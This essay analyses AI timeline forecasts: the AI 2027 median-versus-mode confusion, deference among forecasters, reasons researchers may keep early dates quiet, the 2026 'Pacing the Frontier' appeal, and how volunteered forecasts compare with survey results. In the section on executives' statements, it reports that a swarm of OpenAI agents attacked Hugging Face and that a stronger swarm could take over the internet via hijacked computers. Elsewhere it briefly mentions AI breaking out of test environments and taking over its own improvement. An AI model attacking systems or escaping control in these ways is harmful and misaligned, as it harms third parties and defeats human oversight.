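Someone else in the discussion asked whether *AI 2027* gave a sincere forecast or a date chosen to scare people. Another participant guessed that Kokotajlo and his co-authors gave AI by 2027 perhaps a 10 percent chance, and wanted to publicise it because most people's estimates were far lower. Kokotajlo replied that he had really thought the timeline was that short. At the time of the exchange, he gave AI a 50 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2028, about a year later than he would have said a year before.

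He and his colleagues had finished a draft in December 2024 and spent months revising it. During that time, their work on a forecasting model moved his median to 2028, although 2027 remained his mode, the single year he considered most likely. They thought about moving the story back a year but decided it would take a lot of time and change little of substance. They noted in a footnote on the front page that their medians were somewhat later than 2027. Eli Lifland, a co-author, had a median of about 2031.

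A scenario has to place AGI's arrival in a particular year, and a forecaster's most likely year (the mode) can be earlier than their median. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20 percent chance of arriving in 2027, 15 percent in 2028, 10 percent in 2029 and 8 percent in 2030, and spreads the other 47 percent thinly over later years. Their mode is 2027, but their median is 2030. Timelines often have this long late tail, so if forecasters set their scenarios in the most likely year, the dates that readers remember will usually be earlier than the forecasters' medians, even when nobody exaggerates.

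The scenario gave a single date, and readers had to look elsewhere for the forecast distribution. AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast*, which accompanied the scenario, estimated when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder" for its internal use. After Lifland revised it in May 2025, its two versions had medians of 2029 and 2030 and gave a chance of roughly 25 to 40 percent by the end of 2027. The scenario's date was therefore a serious possibility, but less likely than not. Lifland said in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast episode about the project, that they wrote the scenario because there was a lack of good scenarios that followed events all the way through.

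Some newspapers overstated how far Kokotajlo's forecast had moved. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, his median was 2028 in April 2025, the end of 2029 that August and 2030 in November, a delay of two years. When the group released a new model, the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* compared the old mode with new medians, which added a year or more to the apparent change. They also implied that the forecast on the model's website was Kokotajlo's, but it used the settings of Lifland, whose median had by then reached 2035.

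The AI Futures Project accepted part of the blame because it hadn't reported the old medians very prominently. Lifland had said earlier that the authors perhaps should have signalled the medians more strongly, but he worried that too many caveats would have made them less credible to readers who weren't used to forecasts in that form. If he was right, people who write for the public have a reason to leave out uncertainty. The group's timelines have since moved slightly earlier again, according to its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026).

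### When one estimate looks like many

Repetition can also make a few forecasts look like many. Alexander wrote some of the text of *AI 2027* and appeared on a podcast with its authors, so a reader could easily mistake him for another expert who expects AGI in 2027. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 412*, he stressed that he doesn't represent the AI Futures Project and only rewrites some of its drafts. His own median forecast for AGI is 2034.

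People also adopt each other's forecasts. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (October 2022), Sam Clarke suspected that only a small fraction of the people who gave dates had worked them out for themselves. He also suspected that everyone was treating everyone else's answer as new evidence when the answers all came from "the same (e.g.) ten people", which would make everyone overconfident. He recommended that people name the person they were deferring to instead of just saying "median 2040".

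The loss of information can be large. Suppose that 100 people give a date, but only ten have worked one out independently. If each of those ten dates appears ten times, the average of the 100 answers is as reliable as the average of ten independent ones. Now suppose that one famous forecaster's date appears 55 times and each of the other nine appears five times. The effective number of independent opinions is one divided by the sum of the squared shares:

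1 / (0.55² + 9 × 0.05²) ≈ 3.1

A hundred answers are then worth about three, and the median is whatever the famous forecaster said.

In Clarke's survey *Deference on AI timelines* (2023), 91 users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, a related site, named the people they deferred to most, second most and third most. The two most common answers were themselves and Ajeya Cotra, each given at least twice as often as any other answer. Kokotajlo and Yudkowsky were among those in a middle group. The respondents were volunteers, so the survey can't show how common deference is among AI researchers in general.

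Even the people who named themselves may be less independent than they think. One reader of the results said that hearing Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates had strongly influenced their own view, although they would give those forecasts less weight if they were encountering them for the first time. A commenter on Clarke's 2022 post argued that when people hear a technical reason for a timeline, they can believe they are responding to the reason when they are really trusting the speaker. Clarke admitted to having done this often. Cotra has since written that she defers heavily to engineers at METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, so some of the people who rely on her are indirectly relying on those engineers.

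Some forecasters publish the view they would hold if they ignored other people's opinions. A commenter on *Broad timelines*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, usually gives probabilities close to that independent view to avoid "deference cascades", in which people copy opinions that were themselves copied. This keeps public forecasts more informative. But the commenter's median is somewhat later after taking other people's views into account, so the published median is earlier than the one they actually hold. Someone whose independent view was later than other people's would publish a median later than the one they hold. If everyone published their independent views, published forecasts would therefore be more spread out than people's final opinions.

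Deference can also make selection bias look smaller when it is measured. People who have borrowed a date still believe it, so a survey of expert opinion should count it. But if quiet experts borrow mainly from the ones who publish, the field's opinion will move towards the visible opinion. In the invented field where early forecasters speak most, the true mean is 23.2 years and the visible mean is 11.2. If a randomly chosen half of the silent experts adopted the visible mean as their own forecast, the true mean would fall to 17.2 years and the gap would shrink from twelve years to six. A survey taken after that would find a much smaller bias, even though the same few people were still speaking publicly.

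## Why might researchers who expect AI soon keep quiet?

Other pressures discourage people from publishing early dates. In November 2019, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested that some AI safety researchers were less likely to discuss their estimates publicly if they leaned towards short timelines and a sudden takeoff. When another user asked why, the commenter gave a long list of possible reasons. If such silence is common, public forecasts could skew late, as they did in the invented field when the 3-year group spoke least.

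### Fear of looking extreme or greedy

The commenter thought that people avoid saying terrifying things because it can damage their friendships and reputations. A researcher who expects AI within a few years may not want to seem extreme. Critics may quote the strangest part of the estimate to make its author look like a crackpot. Colleagues who believe the estimate may find it so stressful that they work less well, and people generally prefer to collaborate with optimists.

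The researcher may also worry about AI safety's reputation. If the field seems fringe, talented people may not join it, established AI researchers may avoid it, and donors may give elsewhere. The commenter added that a severe account of the risks could backfire, because a frightened listener has more reason to explain it away.

A forecast that AI will arrive soon looks suspicious when the forecaster is also asking for money. One commenter believed most researchers in the field would strongly avoid anything that sounded like a terrifying prediction followed by a request for funds. If donors and critics suspect, as Jessica Taylor did, that organisations announce short timelines to raise money, an honest researcher who expects AI soon has a reason to keep quiet.

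As evidence that researchers risk being seen this way, the commenter cited a 2016 article in *MIT Technology Review* by Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Etzioni quoted an anonymous AI researcher who called the philosopher Nick Bostrom "a professional scare monger" and likened him to Donald Trump. Etzioni later apologised for using the quotation. The insult was about Bostrom's warnings rather than his timeline, and it didn't stop him from publishing, so it is weak evidence that less famous researchers kept quiet about when they expected AI.

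Researchers may also keep quiet because they think speaking would do harm. To explain why they expect advanced AI soon, they might have to name the methods they think will lead to it, and so encourage others to pursue those methods. Publishing an early forecast could also persuade companies and governments to race each other.

This kind of silence can leave arguments that AGI is far off unanswered. A commenter on Taylor's essay imagined a person, Alice, who won't publicly discuss biological weapons in case terrorists are listening. If another writer argues that such weapons are too hard to make, Alice can't explain why that is wrong without giving instructions. Similarly, a researcher who knows of a promising route to AGI may leave a sceptical essay unchallenged.

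Someone else suggested that researchers could publish their probabilities and say roughly how much of their reasoning they were withholding. Even that can reveal information. According to another comment, Soviet officials noticed that the stated justification for the US Space Shuttle didn't make sense, concluded that it must have a secret use, and built a copy. But one researcher's predicted date reveals much less than a space programme does, especially when many others have already published early dates.

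The 2019 list's author called its contents "mere intuitions and wild speculations", had not discussed some of the reasons with anyone, and had rarely spoken one-on-one with established AI safety researchers. The user who had asked the question was also sceptical, and thought people were more inclined to exaggerate risks than to play them down. This user guessed that saying frightening things was "cool" in the AI safety community, as long as the reasoning wasn't obviously bad, because the rationality community (the circle around LessWrong) was partly built on doing so. The list's author had no idea how strong this effect was, but pointed out that not all AI safety researchers belong to the rationality community.

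They could both be right about different audiences. In the discussion of Taylor's essay, a commenter said that many AI researchers associated short timelines with hype, and feared that the field would lose credibility and funding when the hype collapsed. Those who had lived through the "AI winters", when disappointment with AI led funders to withdraw, were especially worried. A researcher might therefore gain respect on LessWrong for a forecast that would embarrass them at a conference. Forecasts collected from only one of these places would give a misleading picture of what researchers are willing to say.

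### Waiting for someone else to go first

The 2019 comment also suggests how silence could persist even if several people wanted to break it. Suppose 20 researchers know something that would do slightly more harm than good if it became public. Each decides independently whether to publish it, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that publication would help. It takes only one of them to release the information, so the chance that someone does is

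1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88 percent

Some researchers may keep quiet because of the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the one who does is often the one who most overestimates the benefits. A careful researcher who sees that no colleague has published an early date may suspect that they are about to make this mistake. One commenter thought such a researcher should discuss it privately with others, but might say nothing to be safe if they had little time or few contacts.

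A researcher who expects AI soon may learn very little from colleagues' silence. If six colleagues also expect AI soon, and each has a 5 percent chance of having said so publicly, there is about a 74 percent chance that none has. If they are all waiting for someone else to go first, none of them will speak publicly.

The unilateralist's curse is most serious when the first disclosure does nearly all the harm, as it might with instructions for a weapon. One more forecast of early AI matters much less now that so many people have read *AI 2027*. The curse therefore gives an ordinary researcher in 2026 little reason to withhold a forecast, though they may still have a good reason to withhold an unpublished technical idea.

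### Alarming numbers

People on the same forum have made a related argument about estimates of existential risk, the chance that AI will cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's future. Answers to one survey were more pessimistic than earlier public estimates from people who worked on such risks. One participant in the discussion guessed that optimists had been more willing to publish their numbers.

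The participant argued that someone who calls a disaster likely sounds like a prophet of doom, while someone who calls it unlikely but worth preparing for sounds like a sober scientist. They believed this was one reason many scientists and institutions understated the danger of COVID-19 in early 2020. Pessimists also have more explaining to do, because most people assume things will continue roughly as they are. Even someone who doesn't mind criticism may not want to spend time answering it.

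Optimists could also publish more than pessimists even if fear isn't keeping pessimists quiet. People who think society is competent may expect both that AI will go well and that public discussion of it will be useful. Chance could also matter a great deal, since few people publish estimates. If the first person to do so happens to be an optimist, other optimists may feel encouraged to follow.

The participant noticed a problem with one of their own explanations, which is that pessimists who keep quiet to avoid causing a panic should also give cautious answers in a survey. Perhaps they are more afraid of being blamed for a panic than of causing one, in which case they would be franker in an anonymous survey. But the participant expected hidden pessimism mainly because of an impression formed over years of conversations with people at various organisations, which outsiders can't check.

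The argument applies only partly to timelines, because an early date isn't necessarily bad news. A chief executive who expects AI to cure diseases within ten years can say so cheerfully. People who expect AI soon and think the results will be terrible are the most likely to keep quiet. Their silence would make the early forecasts that are public more optimistic than those that are not. It would also make early forecasts look rarer than they are, unless optimists spoke often enough to offset this.

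### What employers forbid

In 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for protection from retaliation if they spoke about the risks of AI. They said that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. Remaining free to criticise an employer could also be expensive, as it was for Daniel Kokotajlo, who gave up shares to do so.

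Both cases concern warnings and criticism, and neither shows a company forbidding anyone to say when they expect AI. An employee may be free to say "2030" but not to describe the unreleased results that make them think so. If laboratory staff expect AI sooner than other experts do, even a rule that silenced all of them equally could make public forecasts put its arrival too late. But the rule wouldn't silence the heads of the laboratories, who often discuss the future of AI.

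### "Wanting to be more forthright"

People who admit to hiding an early forecast for AI are hard to find, partly because the admission can hurt them as much as the forecast would. In the discussion of Taylor's essay, a commenter gave the example of a student who hopes to advise governments and worries that old opinions will count against them. If the student writes "I want to hide my views on this" under their real name, a future employer will know there is something to hide. The commenter said they couldn't share most of their other examples without causing the harms they were describing.

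Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave one of the few first-person accounts in March 2025. In *Import AI 405*, an issue of his newsletter, he wrote that he found himself "wanting to be more forthright" about his belief that powerful AI would arrive soon, probably during the current US presidential term. He was struggling with what that belief would commit him to asking for.

Until then, he had recommended policies that would be useful whether powerful AI arrived in 2030, 2035 or 2040, such as independent testing of AI systems and closer monitoring of the economy. But he was increasingly worried that it would arrive in late 2026 or 2027, in which case these policies would almost certainly not be enough. The stronger options included compulsory testing before release and security strict enough to make life in the laboratories extremely unpleasant. If he was wrong about the date, he might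 regret having argued for them.

Clark also worried that loudly warning people about particular misuses of AI might give someone ideas, much as the 2019 commenter feared that explaining a short timeline would draw attention to dangerous methods. If the misuse didn't happen, he could seem alarmist, and people might ignore later warnings.

Clark gave his timeline in the same sentence in which he wished to be more forthright, so he was not hiding it altogether. He had mainly held back the policies that the timeline seemed to call for. No one could have inferred his timeline from his earlier recommendations, because he had chosen them to suit a wide range of timelines.

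### 1,134 signatures

In July 2026, Clark signed the employees' appeal *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The appeal had 1,134 signatures on its first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and more than 1,200 by the next (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

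Signing probably carried less risk than publishing a warning alone. Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the appeal, and critics could hardly single out one engineer among a thousand. For some signatories, signing alongside others was part of the attraction. In a comment akrolsmir copied with the list, John Schulman of Thinking Machines wrote that the appeal would help to establish "common knowledge", meaning that people would know others shared their concern, and that those others knew it too. Jeff Klingner, a Google engineer, wrote that people at different laboratories in China and the US can coordinate once they see that the rest also want to slow down.

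But nearly a quarter of the 1,134 signed anonymously, so hundreds of people supported the appeal without wanting to be named. The list doesn't include their reasons. They may have worried about their employers, online abuse or future jobs, or simply disliked publicity.

The proportion who signed also varied by company. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reproduces a rough count based on LinkedIn's staff numbers. About 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's staff may be more worried about rapid progress, or they may have felt safer signing something their chief executive had signed. The organisers may also have approached some groups more than others, and Mowshowitz thought they had concentrated on senior people.

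### What a signature reveals about a timeline

The appeal gives no date for advanced AI. It says the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, which a signatory can accept as a description of the companies' beliefs without sharing them. It also says there is a real risk of progress accelerating beyond human control. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2045 but sees a 10 percent chance of a dangerous acceleration before 2030 could honestly sign it.

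Mowshowitz praised the wording because it let people sign without endorsing a particular view of the dangers or agreeing that the time to slow down had come. Nate Soares complained that it was too soft. He suspected that the phrase "emerging risks" would make readers think of AI systems breaking out of secure test environments, while some signatories privately meant the replacement of humanity. If he was right, the people with the most alarming views signed a much milder statement than they would have written themselves.

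The signatories expressed quite different views in their comments. Michael Tontchev, who works on safety tests at Meta, expected superhuman AI between 2029 and 2036. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, but thought it could become so over the next couple of years. Danny Sawyer of Google thought a careless attempt to pace AI could do more harm than good, and signed because he would prefer a planned attempt to a panicked one. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that signatories did not necessarily agree with each other.

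A signature may still be weak evidence of a short timeline. Suppose 30 percent of laboratory employees expect AGI within five years, and they are twice as likely to sign as their colleagues. The share of signatories who expect AGI within five years is then

(0.3 × 2) / (0.3 × 2 + 0.7) ≈ 46 percent

Most signatories would therefore have longer timelines. If 4 percent of all employees signed, about 29 percent of those who didn't would expect AGI within five years, almost the same share as among all staff. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a missing signature is weak evidence about someone's timelines when hardly anyone signs.

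### Have the costs fallen, or have people changed their minds?

More prominent people spoke about rapid progress in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies should improve their models more slowly. He mentioned that Anthropic's warnings had led people to accuse it of hype, "doomerism" and trying to use regulation for its own benefit. Warnings can therefore damage a reputation even when they come from the head of a leading laboratory, though the accusations hadn't stopped him from issuing them.

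Amodei said he had changed his mind over the previous few months, so by his own account he was announcing a new opinion rather than revealing an old one. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face. He worried that in six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. This forecast is about one danger and doesn't give a date for AGI.

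Sam Altman agreed with the essay and said pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Outsiders may not have known about those discussions, but Altman had already stated his view publicly in July, when he told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported.

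Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also co-wrote *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), published the same month. They signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's Greek report *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). The paper says that "some experts" think AI research could be fully automated within the next few years, but doesn't identify which of its authors agree. As with the appeal, signing the paper indicates concern about a possibility, and readers can't infer a personal forecast from it.

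Geoffrey Hinton, another of the 22 authors, thought that beliefs had changed. According to a Chinese report (董, *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*), he wrote in October that the idea of an intelligence explosion was old, but that many frontier researchers had only recently come to believe it could happen soon. He knows many of these researchers, but he can't know what the quiet ones believed earlier.

A sudden increase in public warnings could also happen without anyone changing their mind. Suppose ten researchers have privately expected AI soon for years. The first will say so once one other person has, the second once two others have, and so on up to the tenth, who needs ten. None of them speaks until an outsider publicly predicts that AI will arrive soon. The first researcher then speaks, which is enough for the second, and soon all ten have spoken. To an observer, this would look just like ten people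 changing their minds because of new evidence.

The executives' statements are particularly poor evidence of what others can safely say. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed draft papers for a possible stock-market listing. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, says some people read Amodei's essay as marketing for the listing, though he takes Amodei's worries at face value. Whatever the motive, a chief executive can publish an essay without the manager's permission that a junior researcher may need.

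Clark's case is more informative because he had already said publicly in March 2025 that he expected powerful AI soon, so a sudden shift to short timelines can't explain why he signed the appeal. But the appeal asked only for preparations, much like the policies he had always been comfortable recommending, so he could sign it without being any more forthright than before.

Anthropic has since asked for more. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes legislation that would require testing and auditing and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Clark had listed compulsory testing among the measures he might regret if AI came late. Anthropic's leaders now seem more willing to accept that risk in public, although neither Clark nor Amodei had previously hidden his concerns about AI.

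## How do volunteered forecasts compare with surveyed ones?

If people who expect AI soon are more likely to publish their forecasts, public statements should give earlier dates than surveys of similar people. The main historical test uses a collection of public predictions about human-level AI that MIRI commissioned Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to gather. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala categorised the predictions and used them in papers from 2012 and 2014.

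AI Impacts later reduced the collection from 95 predictions to 65, according to its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, first published in 2015. It removed duplicates, repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, and survey results listed as if they were one person's view, and it added some missing predictions. The collection covers only a small part of all public predictions. By 2018, AI Impacts knew of around 1,300, including survey answers, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022).

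### Turning statements into dates

Most people in the collection didn't give a median, so Armstrong and Sotala converted each statement into one. This can make people seem to disagree when they don't. If one person says AI will come in about 100 years and another says within about 100 years, they probably mean much the same thing, but a conversion could put their medians 50 years apart.

AI Impacts instead recorded up to two dates for each person: a year by which their statement implied AI was more likely than not to exist, and a year by which it implied AI was less likely than not to. Someone who predicts AI in about 2045 gets 2045 for both, while someone who says there will be no AI by 2080 gets only the second. The medians of these dates were 2037 and 2033. Armstrong and Sotala's method gave 2030, so the choice of method alone moved the median by three to seven years.

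With the second date, the collection could include "not by year X" answers, such as Kapor's side of the bet with Kurzweil. Leaving these out had made the collected forecasts look too early. But "yes, by year X" answers can make them look too late. If an interviewer asks someone who expects AI in 2020 whether it will exist by 2060, they will say yes, and the collection will list them under 2060. Surveys often avoid this problem by asking for the median directly. The true difference between public statements and surveys could therefore be larger than AI Impacts measured.

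### Seven comparisons

AI Impacts compared the public statements with six older surveys, one of which covered two groups. It expected surveys to be less selective because people mostly agree to take part before they see the questions, and answering takes little effort and is usually anonymous. The table gives the median date in each survey and in public statements by similar people. A range means that the survey mixed groups whose public statements had different medians.

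| Survey | Respondents | Public statements | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kruel | AI researchers | 2051 | 2062 |
| Kruel | AGI researchers | 2033 | 2031 |
| AGI-09 | AGI researchers | 2033 | 2040 |
| FHI | AGI researchers and others | 2033–2062 | 2050 |
| Klein | Futurists and others | 2030–2062 | 2050 |
| AI@50 | AI researchers and others | 2051–2062 | 2056 |
| Bainbridge | Others | 2062 | 2085 |

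Three of the survey medians are later than the public statements, by 7, 11 and 23 years. One is two years earlier, and three fall within the range for similar people. If the last three count as zero difference, the surveys are later by 5.6 years on average. AI Impacts describes the gap as "on the order of a decade" in its account of the collection, and as less than a decade on its page about publication biases. It calls both estimates rough.

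The Bainbridge survey accounts for much of the average difference, and that comparison is doubtful. The table uses 2062 as the median for public statements by "others", but AI Impacts also gives a median of 2101 for this group's statements since 2000. The lower figure may include three older statements. If the table used 2101, the Bainbridge survey's median would be 16 years earlier than the statements' median, and the average difference across all seven comparisons would be zero.

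AI Impacts counted the Kruel interviews both as public statements and as a survey, so some of the same answers appear on both sides of the comparison. This overlap could hide a real difference between volunteered and surveyed forecasts.

The groups are also tiny. If the six "others" were a random sample, there would be a 3 percent chance (2 × 0.5⁶) that all six fell on the same side of their group's true median. A 95 percent confidence interval for that median would therefore have to run from the earliest of the six dates to the latest. The comparisons provide some evidence that public statements are too early, but they can't show whether the error is two years or fifteen.

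The collection gives evidence against another suspected bias, that people predict AI will arrive within their own lifetimes. If they did, older people should expect it in fewer years, but the correlation between a person's age and the number of years until they expected AI was only −0.017.

### Optimists or experts?

The differences between professions were larger than those between statements and surveys. Among statements made since 2000, the median forecast was 2030 for futurists, 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers and 2101 for everyone else. At the time, AGI was a specialised area, and much AI research aimed at narrower tasks such as playing Go or reading mammograms.

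AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* attributes some of this to the way people choose careers. A person's forecast depends partly on what they know about AI and partly on other things, such as general optimism. Optimists are more likely to go into AI, and people who think human-level AI is feasible soon are more likely to go into AGI research. Even if everyone then learned the same facts, AGI researchers would still expect human-level AI earliest. The argument applies only as far as forecasts depend on personal judgement, and AI Impacts thought they depended on it heavily.

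AI Impacts treated the gaps between the groups' forecasts as a rough upper limit on this bias. The gap was about two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and several more between AI researchers and everyone else. AI Impacts also thought most of the error was in the forecasts of the smaller, more optimistic group. For example, suppose 50 of 1,000 AI researchers work on AGI and expect it 20 years earlier, on average, than the other 950. The average for all 1,000 is then 19 years later than the AGI researchers' average, but only one year earlier than the average for the other 950.

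People can choose their professions without biasing a collection of forecasts, as long as each profession is represented in proportion to its size. In the MIRI collection, AGI researchers made 13 of the statements since 2000, other AI researchers made 16, futurists made 6 and others made 6. AGI researchers made 45 percent of the 29 statements by AI researchers. If they were 5 percent of the field, as in the example, their overrepresentation would make the average forecast about eight years too early, even if the people who spoke were typical of their own profession. The seven comparisons don't measure this error, because they match people with others from similar groups.

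AGI researchers might instead expect AI sooner because they know more about it. Students who go into AGI research might already expect AGI 18 years earlier than their classmates, and nothing they learn changes their minds. Or they might start with the same forecasts as their classmates, then learn something that brings their own forward by 18 years. A collection of statements by working researchers would look identical in both cases. Telling them apart would require forecasts from the same people before and after they specialised, which the MIRI collection doesn't have.

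The gap may also exist because the two groups made their predictions at different times. For decades, people had predicted that AI was roughly the same number of years away, so predictions made in 2001 would tend to give earlier dates than those made in 2011. AI Impacts hadn't checked whether the AGI researchers' predictions were older.

Later evidence hasn't settled the matter. Epoch AI found that people with early and late timelines predicted the events of 2025 about equally well. This is slight evidence against the idea that the early group knows more, though people who agree about next year can still disagree about what will follow. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) noted that the largest group in one earlier survey was 72 participants in an AGI conference, who might be predisposed to early dates. It aimed its own expert survey at people in AI and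 robotics who didn't focus on AGI, conjecturing that they would be more cautious. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) listed experts' optimism as a weakness of surveys, but it cited AI Impacts, so it isn't independent support.

### Who expects what in 2026

Well-known public forecasts are still earlier than the medians of the largest surveys. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* contrasts a study of experts with statements by two lab leaders, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk. Both named a date by which they thought AI would arrive, but neither gave a median.

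The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives newer figures from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. The institute also puts the same questions to superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting events.

The table below compares these forecasts with others. The AI Futures Project's model has a median of 2030.5 for superintelligence, according to *TasteVal* (2026), a study of how well AI systems choose experiments. The AI Impacts survey figures come from Portfolio. The Cybernews median is calculated from Playtech's report that 46.6 percent of respondents thought AGI already existed or would arrive within two years, and another 19.4 percent expected it in three to five years.

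| Who | When they answered | Milestone | Median or stated date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | Late 2024 | AI more intelligent than any single human | End of 2025 (stated) |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Early 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost all things | 2026 or 2027 (stated) |
| Metaculus users | Mid-2025 | "Weakly general AI" | January 2027 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | November 2025 | AGI | 2030 |
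| Eli Lifland, AI Futures Project | Around the end of 2025 | AGI | 2035 |
| AI Futures Project's model | Cited in October 2026 | Superintelligence | Mid-2030 |
| 103 AI researchers, Cybernews poll | October 2026 | AGI, loosely defined | About 2029 |
| Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists, if this happens before 2100 | 2047 |
| Expert panel | April–May 2026 | The same | 2050 |
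| Published AI authors, AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | HLMI | 2042 |
| The same authors | December 2024 | Every occupation fully automatable | 2098 |

The laboratory leaders in this table may be typical of the people they work with, so selection may not explain why they appear about 20 years more optimistic than the typical expert. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that 91 percent of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of US adults. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then, compared with 5 percent of US workers.

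These answers suggest that very high expectations are common at Anthropic well beyond its most prominent people. They don't show how many staff shared Amodei's dates, and a Nobel-level discovery is a different milestone from his. As with the AGI researchers of the 2000s, optimists may have chosen to work at Anthropic, or staff may have learned something from working on the models that raised their expectations.

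### Differences that aren't selection

The choice of milestone can produce a larger gap than any other in the table. Kokotajlo's median is 12 years earlier than the surveyed authors' date for HLMI, but 68 years earlier than their date for automating every occupation. The milestone made an even bigger difference in the first survey in the series. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported a combined forecast of a 50 percent chance of HLMI within 45 years, and of full automation of labour within 122 years.

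Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the AI Impacts surveys and found evidence that the HLMI results, which give the earlier of these two figures, received far more coverage than the occupation results. He combined both, and in his analysis the median expert gives a 20 percent chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. Anyone who compares public forecasts with the HLMI median alone is therefore using a survey result that others have already selected.

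Adamczewski also estimated that a quarter of the experts gave full automation more than a 60 percent chance by 2048, and that another quarter gave it less than 1 percent. Someone who publishes a median in the early 2030s would probably be in the first group, so many researchers may share that view even though it is far from typical.

Metaculus milestones with similar names can differ greatly. *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?* (Grilo, 2025) used the site's definition of superintelligent AI, which requires an AI to match the best humans at any task people could do in 2021, including sport and preparing food. One commenter on the post thought that a system that was clearly not a general intelligence could meet all the conditions of a separate Metaculus question about AGI.

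Forecasts also go out of date. The median HLMI forecast in the AI Impacts surveys was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. If it had continued to fall by five years annually, it would have reached about 2037 by November 2025, when Kokotajlo's median was 2030. The gap between the two would then be seven years instead of twelve.

That pace may not have continued. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute twice asked its panel how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale with credit cards at level 7 and the rise of humans at level 10. The experts' average rose only from 7.86 to 8.06. Individual forecasts can also move later, as Lifland's did, from about 2031 to 2035.

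The Forecasting Research Institute's dates are also conditional. Its median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The forecasts of a 25 percent chance by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065 all assume that this happens. If we treat these answers as one person's forecast and multiply by 0.8, the overall chance is 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. It would reach 50 percent in about 2057.

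The condition therefore makes the panel look about seven years closer to the early forecasters than it is. But the requirement that most panellists agree AGI exists makes the panel look further away than it is. Some might take years to accept that AGI exists, and the definition is strict, requiring the AI to outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation and to cost no more than five times as much as human labour to run.

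### When surveys disagree with each other

The panel's median is eight years later than the published authors' median for HLMI, even though its milestone sounds easier in some ways. HLMI covers every task and requires machines to be cheaper than people, while the panel's definition excludes physical work and allows AI to cost more. The Cybernews poll's median is about 13 years earlier than the HLMI median and slightly earlier than Kokotajlo's forecast. Survey medians for broadly similar milestones therefore range from 2029 to 2050, although all the respondents were answering questions set by other people.

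In AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, as in the 2023 survey, question wording alone moved the combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 17 years. A gap of ten or twenty years between a public forecast and a survey is therefore not enough to show selection bias.

Scott Alexander's forecast is one of the easier ones to compare with the panel's, because both milestones exclude physical work. His median of 2034 is 16 years earlier than the panel's, and his 75 percent date is 20 years earlier, even though the panel's dates assume that AGI arrives this century. Differences between the milestones probably don't explain the whole gap. But Alexander is one writer, and a large panel will always include some people whose forecasts are 16 years from its median.

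Asking about a fixed year also makes forecasts easier to compare, though the outcomes still have to match. *Introducing LEAP*, a summary of the panel's first results, reports that the average expert gives a 23 percent chance that by 2030 AI will write prize-worthy novels, compress years of research into days or weeks, outcompete any software engineer and develop new cures for cancer. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 91 percent of Anthropic staff who expect a Nobel-level discovery, because it is an average probability for several achievements together, while the 91 percent is the share of people who expect a single one. A reader also argued that the summary misreported the answers to this question.

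### Risk estimates and a refused bet

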